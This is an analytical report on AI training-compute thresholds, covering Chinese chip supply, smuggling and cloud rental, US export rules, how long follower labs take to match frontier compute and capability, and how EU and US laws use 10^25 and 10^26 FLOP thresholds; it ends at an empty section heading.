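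All of these forecasts put China far behind the United States, but they still imply a lot of capacity relative to a fixed threshold. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 26 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, each taking 100 days. About half of Huawei's chips this year are the Ascend 950PR, which has the slower memory and is better suited to inference. The remaining chips would still be enough for about 15 runs, and even the lowest estimate from the Institute for Progress would be enough for four. The shortage is therefore a much bigger obstacle to matching the largest run than to passing 10^26 FLOP.

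Chinese companies other than Huawei make chips too. Cunningham gives figures of about 142,000 chips for Cambricon in 2025 and 52,000 for Iluvatar CoreX by the middle of that year. A developer can't easily combine chips from several makers in one training run, because they use different software and connections. But the other companies' chips can be used for experiments and inference, which frees Huawei's chips for training.

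### Large runs on Chinese chips

The biggest documented run on Chinese chips is by Meituan, a food-delivery company. Its LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only about 48 billion are active for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the model, gives more than 35 trillion training tokens, so

6 × (48×10^9) × (35×10^12) ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP

which only just reaches the 10^25 threshold. With all 1.6 trillion parameters active, the same training would have taken about 3.4×10^26 FLOP. "Trillion-parameter model" therefore says little about how much compute a run took.

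TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reported that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Meituan hasn't named the chip. Cunningham thinks it was the Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan said each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That seems to rule out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes. According to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, others have concluded it was the 910C from clues such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die.

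Both could be right about the hardware if Meituan counts each die as an accelerator. A 910C has two dies, each about as fast as a whole 910B, so 50,000 accelerators would come to about 19,000 H100-equivalents whether they are 910Bs or 910C dies.

Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about a month on the whole cluster. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests at least two million. If so, the chips averaged no more than about 15% of their peak speed, including time lost to failures. Meituan finished the run without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Even at Cunningham's faster rate, the same cluster would need about 11 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

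Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips could train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. At the 49-day pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little under seven months, which is feasible.

Training K3 probably took about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, assuming Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. Moonshot and Meituan add two Chinese developers to those above 10^25 FLOP, for a total of six, but they don't change the number of countries.

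Other Chinese developers have had more trouble. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In a leaked investor call in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to around 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough in theory for 3×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Cunningham concludes that these chips could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence that DeepSeek pretrained its latest model, V4, on Huawei hardware.

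*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that a growing number of Chinese labs are moving earlier phases of training onto domestic chips. Cunningham still thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Meituan's result shows that a Chinese company can train at 10^25 FLOP without Nvidia chips, but nobody has shown this at 10^26 FLOP.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

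Chinese developers have mostly trained on foreign hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models they examined from 2017 to 2024 used Western chips. In 2025 Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI server market and Chinese chipmakers had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

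Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for the Chinese market. It legally delivered roughly a million chips there in 2024, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910B chips. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licenses for the much stronger H200 case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

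The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, with faster memory. In a scenario for what the policy might allow, McGuire calculated that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. That computing power would be over three times Huawei's projected output for 2026.

#### Smuggling

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will produce this year.

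Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The figures differ because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia shows up only in China's figures. This explains the gap but doesn't show that the servers held restricted chips, and the customs category includes ordinary servers too. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary ones.

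The total of 1.5 gigawatts also draws on SemiAnalysis's private data, so it's harder to judge than the trade figures. Even if the true total is only half that, smuggling has added about as much capacity as eight sites the size of Horinger.

#### Renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent time on chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said in guidance in May that exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world.

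Outsiders can only guess how much compute Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is essentially the American cloud companies' total of roughly 16 million minus what US labs use, so it's a ceiling rather than a likely value. But even 670,000 would be enough for two runs of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if the chips were in two large clusters. China's access to the largest runs may therefore depend more on renting from foreign cloud companies than on Huawei's chips.

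### The November 2026 rule

A US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States.

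The effects began before any licensing decisions. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

The November rule may still let Chinese firms use chips in data centers inside the United States. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting only rentals in foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. The Commerce Department described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. In December, Nanos and colleagues still described it as legal for Chinese companies to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.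 A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would apply export controls to rentals in both foreign and U.S. data centers.

In the near term, the rule will probably reduce the size of Chinese developers' largest training runs more than the number of Chinese developers that can do a 10^26 FLOP run. Huawei makes enough chips for runs of that size, but the largest clusters of Nvidia chips are outside China.

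### Countries that host chips for others

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is the best-documented case of one country hosting a cluster for another country's developer. According to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026), ByteDance planned to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there, worth about $2.5 billion, which Aolani Cloud would own and operate. At about 2.5 H100s per chip, that is 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger. The Malaysian cluster could do about 2.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

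This cluster would give Malaysia enough chips for a run above 10^26 FLOP if chips are counted by territory, but if they are counted by developer, it would add to China's capacity and not to Malaysia's. Malaysia's government has some control over the site, China's over ByteDance, and the American government over the supply of chips. After the November rule, the American government may be the one that decides whether clusters like this get built.

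The United Arab Emirates has more of an AI program of its own. McGuire reported that the United States planned to sell it 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could complete a training run of 2.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly 70 times the compute that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute used to train Falcon-180B. The institute would need access to most of the chips to train at that scale, which would be harder if some were rented to foreign developers.

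Unlike Malaysia, France and Saudi Arabia each have a local developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Renting enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost $120 to $240 million, which Aramco could easily afford and Mistral probably could too. Either country could therefore join the United States at that level without building a large data center of its own.

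## How long followers take to reach a given scale

Half of the developers known to have followed OpenAI past 10^25 FLOP did so within 13.5 months of GPT-4's release. At 10^26 FLOP, outsiders know of only three followers after nearly 22 months. Followers lag much less in capability than in training compute. Chinese models have trailed American ones in capability by about seven months on average, even though the best Chinese model of mid-2026 probably used about as much training compute as GPT-4, which was then more than three years old.

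### Who passed 10^25 FLOP, and when

Combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the dates on which developers announced their models gives this order:

| Developer | First model at 10^25 FLOP or more | Announced | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 9 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 10 |
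| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 |
| Aramco | Metabrain | March 2024 | 12 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 15 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 17 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | October 2024 | 19 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 30 |

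The median of the 12 lags is 13.5 months, and a single error wouldn't change it much. For example, Epoch AI estimated from the cost of Mistral Large that its training took 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If the true figure was below 10^25, Mistral first passed the threshold with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, which would raise the median to 15.5 months. ByteDance sold several versions of Doubao-pro, and using the date of the first, May 2024, would lower the median to 13 months.

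These lags are measured between announcement dates, so a developer that tests a finished model for months before announcing it will look slower than it was.

### The same exercise at 10^26 FLOP

| Developer | First model at 10^26 FLOP or more | Estimate (FLOP) | Announced | Months after Grok-3 | Months since its own first 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 3.5×10^26 | February 2025 | 0 | 6 |
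| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 2.1×10^26 | February 2025 | under 1 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | May 2025 | 3 | 14 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2–5×10^26 | November 2025 | 9 | 23 |

xAI was the tenth developer to pass 10^25 FLOP and the first to pass 10^26, only six months later. A developer's lag at one size is clearly a poor guide to its lag at the next.

The median lag of the three followers is 3 months, but that figure depends entirely on the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4, which is close to a guess. If Opus 4 fell short of 10^26, Anthropic probably passed the threshold with Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, which would make the median 9 months.

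### The developers who haven't crossed yet

Both medians are too low as estimates of how long a follower takes to reach a given scale, because they leave out developers that are still working toward it. Each of these developers has a lag at least as long as the time since the leader reached that scale, so including them can only raise the median.

Meituan and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, appear to have passed 10^25 FLOP in 2026, about three years or more after GPT-4. Including them raises the median lag from 13.5 to 15.5 months.

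At 10^26 FLOP the bias is much larger. A fairer calculation starts with a fixed group, such as the 12 developers other than xAI that had passed 10^25 by September 2025. Only three of them are known to have reached 10^26 by early December 2026. The median for the whole group is still unknown, but it is more than 21 months unless at least four others have crossed 10^26 unnoticed. Meta could easily have done so, since it has plenty of chips. Inflection AI almost certainly hasn't, because it stopped training large models.

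Comparing the two thresholds at the same length of time after the first model passed each one also avoids the bias. At the end of 2024, nearly 22 months after GPT-4, ten followers had passed 10^25 FLOP. Nearly 22 months after Grok-3, only three are known to have passed 10^26. Developers disclose less than they did in 2024, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Followers therefore seem to be taking longer to reach 10^26 FLOP than they took to reach 10^25.

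### Chinese developers up to January 2025

A list of first crossings uses only one model per developer. Epoch AI has also fitted growth trends to the largest language models from China and from everywhere else, using its database as of January 7, 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one developer was headquartered in China. After dropping models without a date or a compute figure, it had 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others.

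Most of those models were small, so Epoch AI used a *rolling top ten*, which kept a model if it was among the ten largest from its group when it came out. This tracks the largest models in each group without depending on one or two record runs. Because Epoch AI applied the filter to all kinds of AI before selecting the language and multimodal models, it removed the small language models from before 2020. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

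Training compute for Chinese models had grown 2.9x a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x a year for models developed elsewhere. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level the trend elsewhere had already reached.

A similar curve with a sudden jump in April 2021 gives Chinese growth of 3.5x a year and a catch-up time of 1.5 years. That curve fitted slightly better by Epoch AI's first criterion, but the difference was so small that Epoch AI used other tests to choose between the curves. Using only the largest model on each side gives growth of 3.1x a year for China and 4.2x for the other side. The exact rates depend on the method, but Chinese growth is slower in every version.

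Growth of 2.9x a year for two years multiplies compute by 8.4, and growth of 3.5x a year for a year and a half multiplies it by 6.5. The two fits therefore imply a compute gap of roughly seven- or eightfold in January 2025.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models from 2026 show what happened next. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro:

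6 × (49×10^9) × (33×10^12) ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP

A simple estimate puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which is less than half of GPT-4's compute and 3% short of 10^25. A fuller calculation raised the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B by 7%. The same increase would put V4-Pro at about 1.04×10^25, and post-training adds more. DeepSeek may therefore have just crossed the threshold, about three years after OpenAI. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

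Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, is harder to pin down. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, but there is no public count of training tokens. The answer has to be a range:

| Assumed training tokens | Reason for the assumption | Kimi K3's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Moonshot's previous large model, Kimi K2 | 9.7×10^24 |
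| 33 trillion | Same as DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1×10^25 |
| 35 trillion | Same as Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | 2.2×10^25 |
| 50 trillion | About half as much again as DeepSeek | 3.1×10^25 |

The first row is unlikely because Moonshot's competitors all moved to more than 30 trillion tokens. About 2.2×10^25 FLOP is a reasonable middle estimate, close to the earlier estimate of 2.4×10^25.

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters, so training K2 took about 3.0×10^24 FLOP. On the middle estimate, Moonshot's largest run grew about sevenfold in a year, faster than the leaders' average. DeepSeek's largest run grew less than threefold between V3, in December 2024, and V4-Pro.

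The largest known Chinese training run has barely grown since 2024, when ByteDance's Doubao-pro took about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the middle estimate for K3. If the largest Chinese run had kept growing 2.9x a year from that level, it would have reached about 1.6×10^26 FLOP by July 2026. ByteDance or Alibaba could have done a run of that size without disclosing it. But on public evidence, Chinese developers have fallen below even the slower of Epoch AI's two trends, and the gap to the largest known run at the time, Grok 4, had widened to about 23-fold.

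### Looking back and looking forward

K3's distance from the leader can be expressed as a length of time in two ways. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is a measurement of the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides move at the same speed.

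K3's training compute is close to that of GPT-4 (2.1×10^25 FLOP, March 2023), so its backward-looking lag is about 40 months. If K3 actually used somewhat more compute than GPT-4, the comparison is with Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023), and the lag is 31 months.

At their old growth rate of 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would take 3.6 years to go from training runs of 2.2×10^25 FLOP to GPT-6 Astra's nearly 10^27 FLOP, so the projected lag is even longer. At the leaders' average of 5x a year, they would take 2.4 years. Growth at either rate would also require far more chips than they have shown they can bring together for one run.

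### The gap in capability

Capability gaps are much shorter. Epoch AI measures them with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each benchmark a difficulty (how capable a model must be to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). It then gives each model the capability score that best fits all its results, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

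For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year.

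Kimi K3 had no official ECI score when it came out, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from early results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and implies a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Smooth trend lines through the best models of each country give a gap of 6.1 months.

To estimate the future gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026 and which has an estimated score of 161. If Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) continue on their own trends, they will match it in late December 2026, almost nine months after its release. The trend for all leading Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the release.

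K3's gap can't be compared directly with the seven-month average, though it is much shorter. A follower is closest on the day it releases a new model, then falls a day further behind each day until it releases a better one. Epoch AI's average includes all those days, while scaling01 measured K3 at launch. K3's gap should be compared with Epoch AI's minimum of four months, and it was no shorter than that. If no Chinese lab had released a better model by mid-September, K3's gap would have grown to six or seven months by then. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 that month, more than ten points above scaling01's estimate for K3.

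#### It depends on the test

The size of K3's gap changes enormously with the measure:

| Measure | K3's backward-looking gap in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | none, K3 ranked first |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | more than 7 months |
| Training compute | 31–40 months |

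Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills, biology or very long documents. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and it does not adjust for benchmark difficulty. K3 did well at the useful work that these measures emphasize, but a developer can also aim its training at well-known tests.

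Cyber skills are a good check because Moonshot left them out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to build working attacks on recent flaws in the V8 browser engine. The previous best open-weight model scored 24%, and the best closed models were well ahead. K3 completed a longer attack scenario in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a somewhat smaller gap. By October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, led by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, lagged by 6 to 7 months in cyber skills.

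DeepSeek similarly places its own V4-Pro about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models in reasoning, and says the model also trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge.

### How a follower with less compute stays close

The lag is 40 months in compute but 5 months in capability, partly because K3's compute is being compared with that of the largest run rather than that of the models it competes with. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so K3's competitors may have used much less compute than the largest run.

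Algorithmic progress shortens the lag further. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each FLOP go three times as far, the leader's *effective* compute grows 15-fold a year. For a follower using the same algorithms, the lag formula then uses growth of 15x a year instead of 5x, which gives the last column:

| Compute of the leading model (FLOP) | K3's compute gap | Lag from compute growth alone | Lag with algorithmic progress |
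|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.5x | 11 months | 7 months |
| 5×10^26 | 23x | 23 months | 14 months |
| 10^27 | 45x | 28 months | 17 months |

The predicted lag in the first row is 7 months, close to the 4 to 5 months that scaling01 found. If the leading models were as large as in the last row, K3's lag was about a year shorter than its compute would suggest. Nobody outside the labs knows the compute of GPT-5.4 Pro, so it's impossible to say how much the predicted and observed lags differ, but the difference is probably months rather than years.

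**Copying known methods** could explain some of the rest. A leader has to run the experiments that fail, while a follower can start with what worked. Chinese labs also publish a lot and borrow from each other. DeepSeek trained V4 with the Muon optimizer after Moonshot had used a variant of it for K2, and Moonshot's K3 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, reports that K3 improved scaling efficiency 2.5-fold over K2.

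Moonshot had good reason to look for such gains. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

**Distillation**, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower benefit from the compute used to train the stronger model. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese labs, but how much distillation helped them is unknown. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025. This could be a sign of distillation, but scaling01 says the evidence is weak, and catching up may simply be easier. American startups use distillation too. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training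 data for its model Inkling.

**Leading labs delay releasing models.** Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the release date that scaling01 used. Counting from February would lengthen the forward-looking gap from almost nine months to about ten. In scaling01's view, more thorough safety testing at American labs could hide about another month of the gap.

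A follower can also make up for a smaller model by letting it think longer. DeepSeek found that with a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning but still trailed on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Benchmark results usually omit the cost of running the model. scaling01 argues that K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals, so the capability gap is larger for anyone who pays to run the model.

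### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

Analysts disagree widely about how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate mainly reflects better algorithms. A follower may improve much faster because it can also use better post-training, data generated by stronger models, and other people's discoveries.

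A more direct method is to pick a benchmark score, find the first model to reach it, and track the models that later reached it with less and less compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from the Artificial Analysis index, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of nearly 60x. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the compute.

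The rate matters a great deal for followers. Suppose a developer has a twentieth of the leader's compute and never gets more:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the follower can match the leader's present model |
|---|---|
| 3x | 2.7 years |
| 16x | 13 months |
| 60x | 9 months |

The main objection to the high figures is that they vary too much to trust. At individual score levels, the rate ranges from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The most extreme rates occur when the first model to reach a level was inefficient. For example, Grok-3 was the first model with a compute estimate to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with about a tenth of the compute. That gap reflects Grok-3's inefficiency rather than a tenfold improvement in algorithms within a week.

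Removing Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that critics consider inefficient, lowers the weighted average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x, so these outliers don't fully explain the results. The more serious problems are that later models may be more closely tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. Many closed models also have no compute estimate, so the first efficient model at a given level may be missing from the data.

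The two sides disagree less in their predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8×10^24 FLOP in September 2025. The advocate of the high figures expected someone to match its score within a year using 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold saving, with a very wide interval. A critic expected about 3×10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold saving. Both savings are far above threefold, and 10x to 20x a year seems a fair estimate for benchmark scores. The rate for real work is probably lower.

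Newer cases also point to fast progress. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that within months, DeepSeek's new base model performed on par with V4-Pro's with substantially fewer active parameters. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data. It ran the comparison itself, and the new model used less total compute only if it wasn't trained on proportionally more tokens. Magic claims to have matched V4-Pro's base model with a fiftieth of its compute, which would be a much larger saving.

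### Do efficiency gains help followers or leaders?

Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that cheaper training gives followers access to existing capabilities, while the richest developers, who benefit from the same improvements, are likely to reach new ones first. The delay before followers reach those new capabilities gives governments and companies time to prepare defenses.

The first half of the argument fits the ECI data well. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 with 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Two years later, Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with 2.3×10^24 FLOP, a ninth as much. DeepSeek and Moonshot both beat GPT-4 with about a sixth or a seventh of its compute. They did so roughly a year or more before either came near 10^25 FLOP, so a count of developers above that threshold would have missed them both.

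The second half also holds if "the richest" means the leading American labs as a group. In the month that Gemma 3 27B appeared, Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models never catch up on scaling01's trend lines for that index. A forecast based on the Artificial Analysis index has Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but it relies on a recent burst of progress and on a test that favors Chinese models.

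Within the leading group, models trained with more compute have not always been more capable. xAI's Grok-3 took 3.5×10^26 FLOP and scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), no better than DeepSeek-R1, which had come out a month earlier and took about one ninetieth of the compute. R1 reasons before answering, and xAI had not yet applied this method, the most important new one, to the tested version of Grok-3. xAI later released Grok 4, which took 5×10^26 FLOP, but OpenAI beat it a month later with GPT-5, which Epoch AI tentatively estimates took 6.6×10^25 FLOP.

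Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument assumes that the leader has the new methods as well as more compute. A developer with ten times the compute but last year's methods can lose to a follower with newer ones, especially when efficiency improves more than tenfold in a year. Leaders can extend their advantage by keeping their methods secret, but R1's developers published theirs, so everyone else could use them.

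Defenders have also had little time to prepare. Going by the cyber index, freely downloadable models gain an ability about half a year after it appears in a closed American model, and after that no developer can withdraw it.

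## Fixed and moving thresholds in law

The main laws that use compute thresholds all use fixed ones. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and covers roughly 7 to 11 developers. The California and New York laws use 10^26 FLOP and cover about four. Kumar and Manning have described how a threshold could instead rise with the largest training run.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue or spending test | Developers covered |
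|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None | 7 to 11 |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | For the heavier duties | about 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | 10^26 | For the heavier duties | about 4 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill, since revised | 10^26 | For the heavier duties | about 4 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | None | none known |
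| US AI Diffusion Framework | Withdrawn in May 2025 | 10^26 | None | none, withdrawn before developers had to comply |

The last column gives estimates based on known training runs, not official figures.

### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and its provider then has to assess and reduce that risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test, so a startup and Google face the same threshold. According to Kumar and Manning, the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold.

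California's law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Because starting a run is enough, a company can fall under the law months before outsiders hear of its model.

All frontier developers in California have some duties, and "large" ones have more. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Changing that definition now requires a new law.

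New York also uses its revenue test only to decide which developers count as large, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, instead counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. That would exempt a well-funded startup with no sales, however large its training run. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported in October.

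The two US rules were withdrawn before they could have much effect. President Trump revoked the executive order about a month before xAI announced Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP.

#### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed definitions of the federal proposals. It was introduced in July 2026 and, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), referred to House committees on July 23. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers above 10^26 operations into three tiers. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies. The duties below come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

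| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

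These tiers hardly separate today's developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all be very large, and xAI probably would be too, since it belongs to SpaceX. The tiers would matter more for newcomers. Reflection AI's lease costs $150 million a month, so if it used all the chips for development, it would spend more than $1 billion in under seven months. If it then trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer, but it wouldn't be in the large tier until its revenue passed $50 million.

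Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these figures may change. The bill now has two rivals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison from December 4, describes the MONITOR Act as a licensing system under which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block a release. Both would also need to define the models they cover. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier labs" and gives no compute figure.

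Executive action may affect developers sooner than any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

#### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. The investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

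Many startups could raise the $12 to $24 million needed to rent chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so Sacks has a point about cost. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most AI startups build on other companies' models and never do a run that large. Whether those startups would stay exempt depends on how the law treats modified models.

A lower threshold doesn't by itself make a law stricter. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the draft would cover more developers.

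### Why the legal count is below the world count

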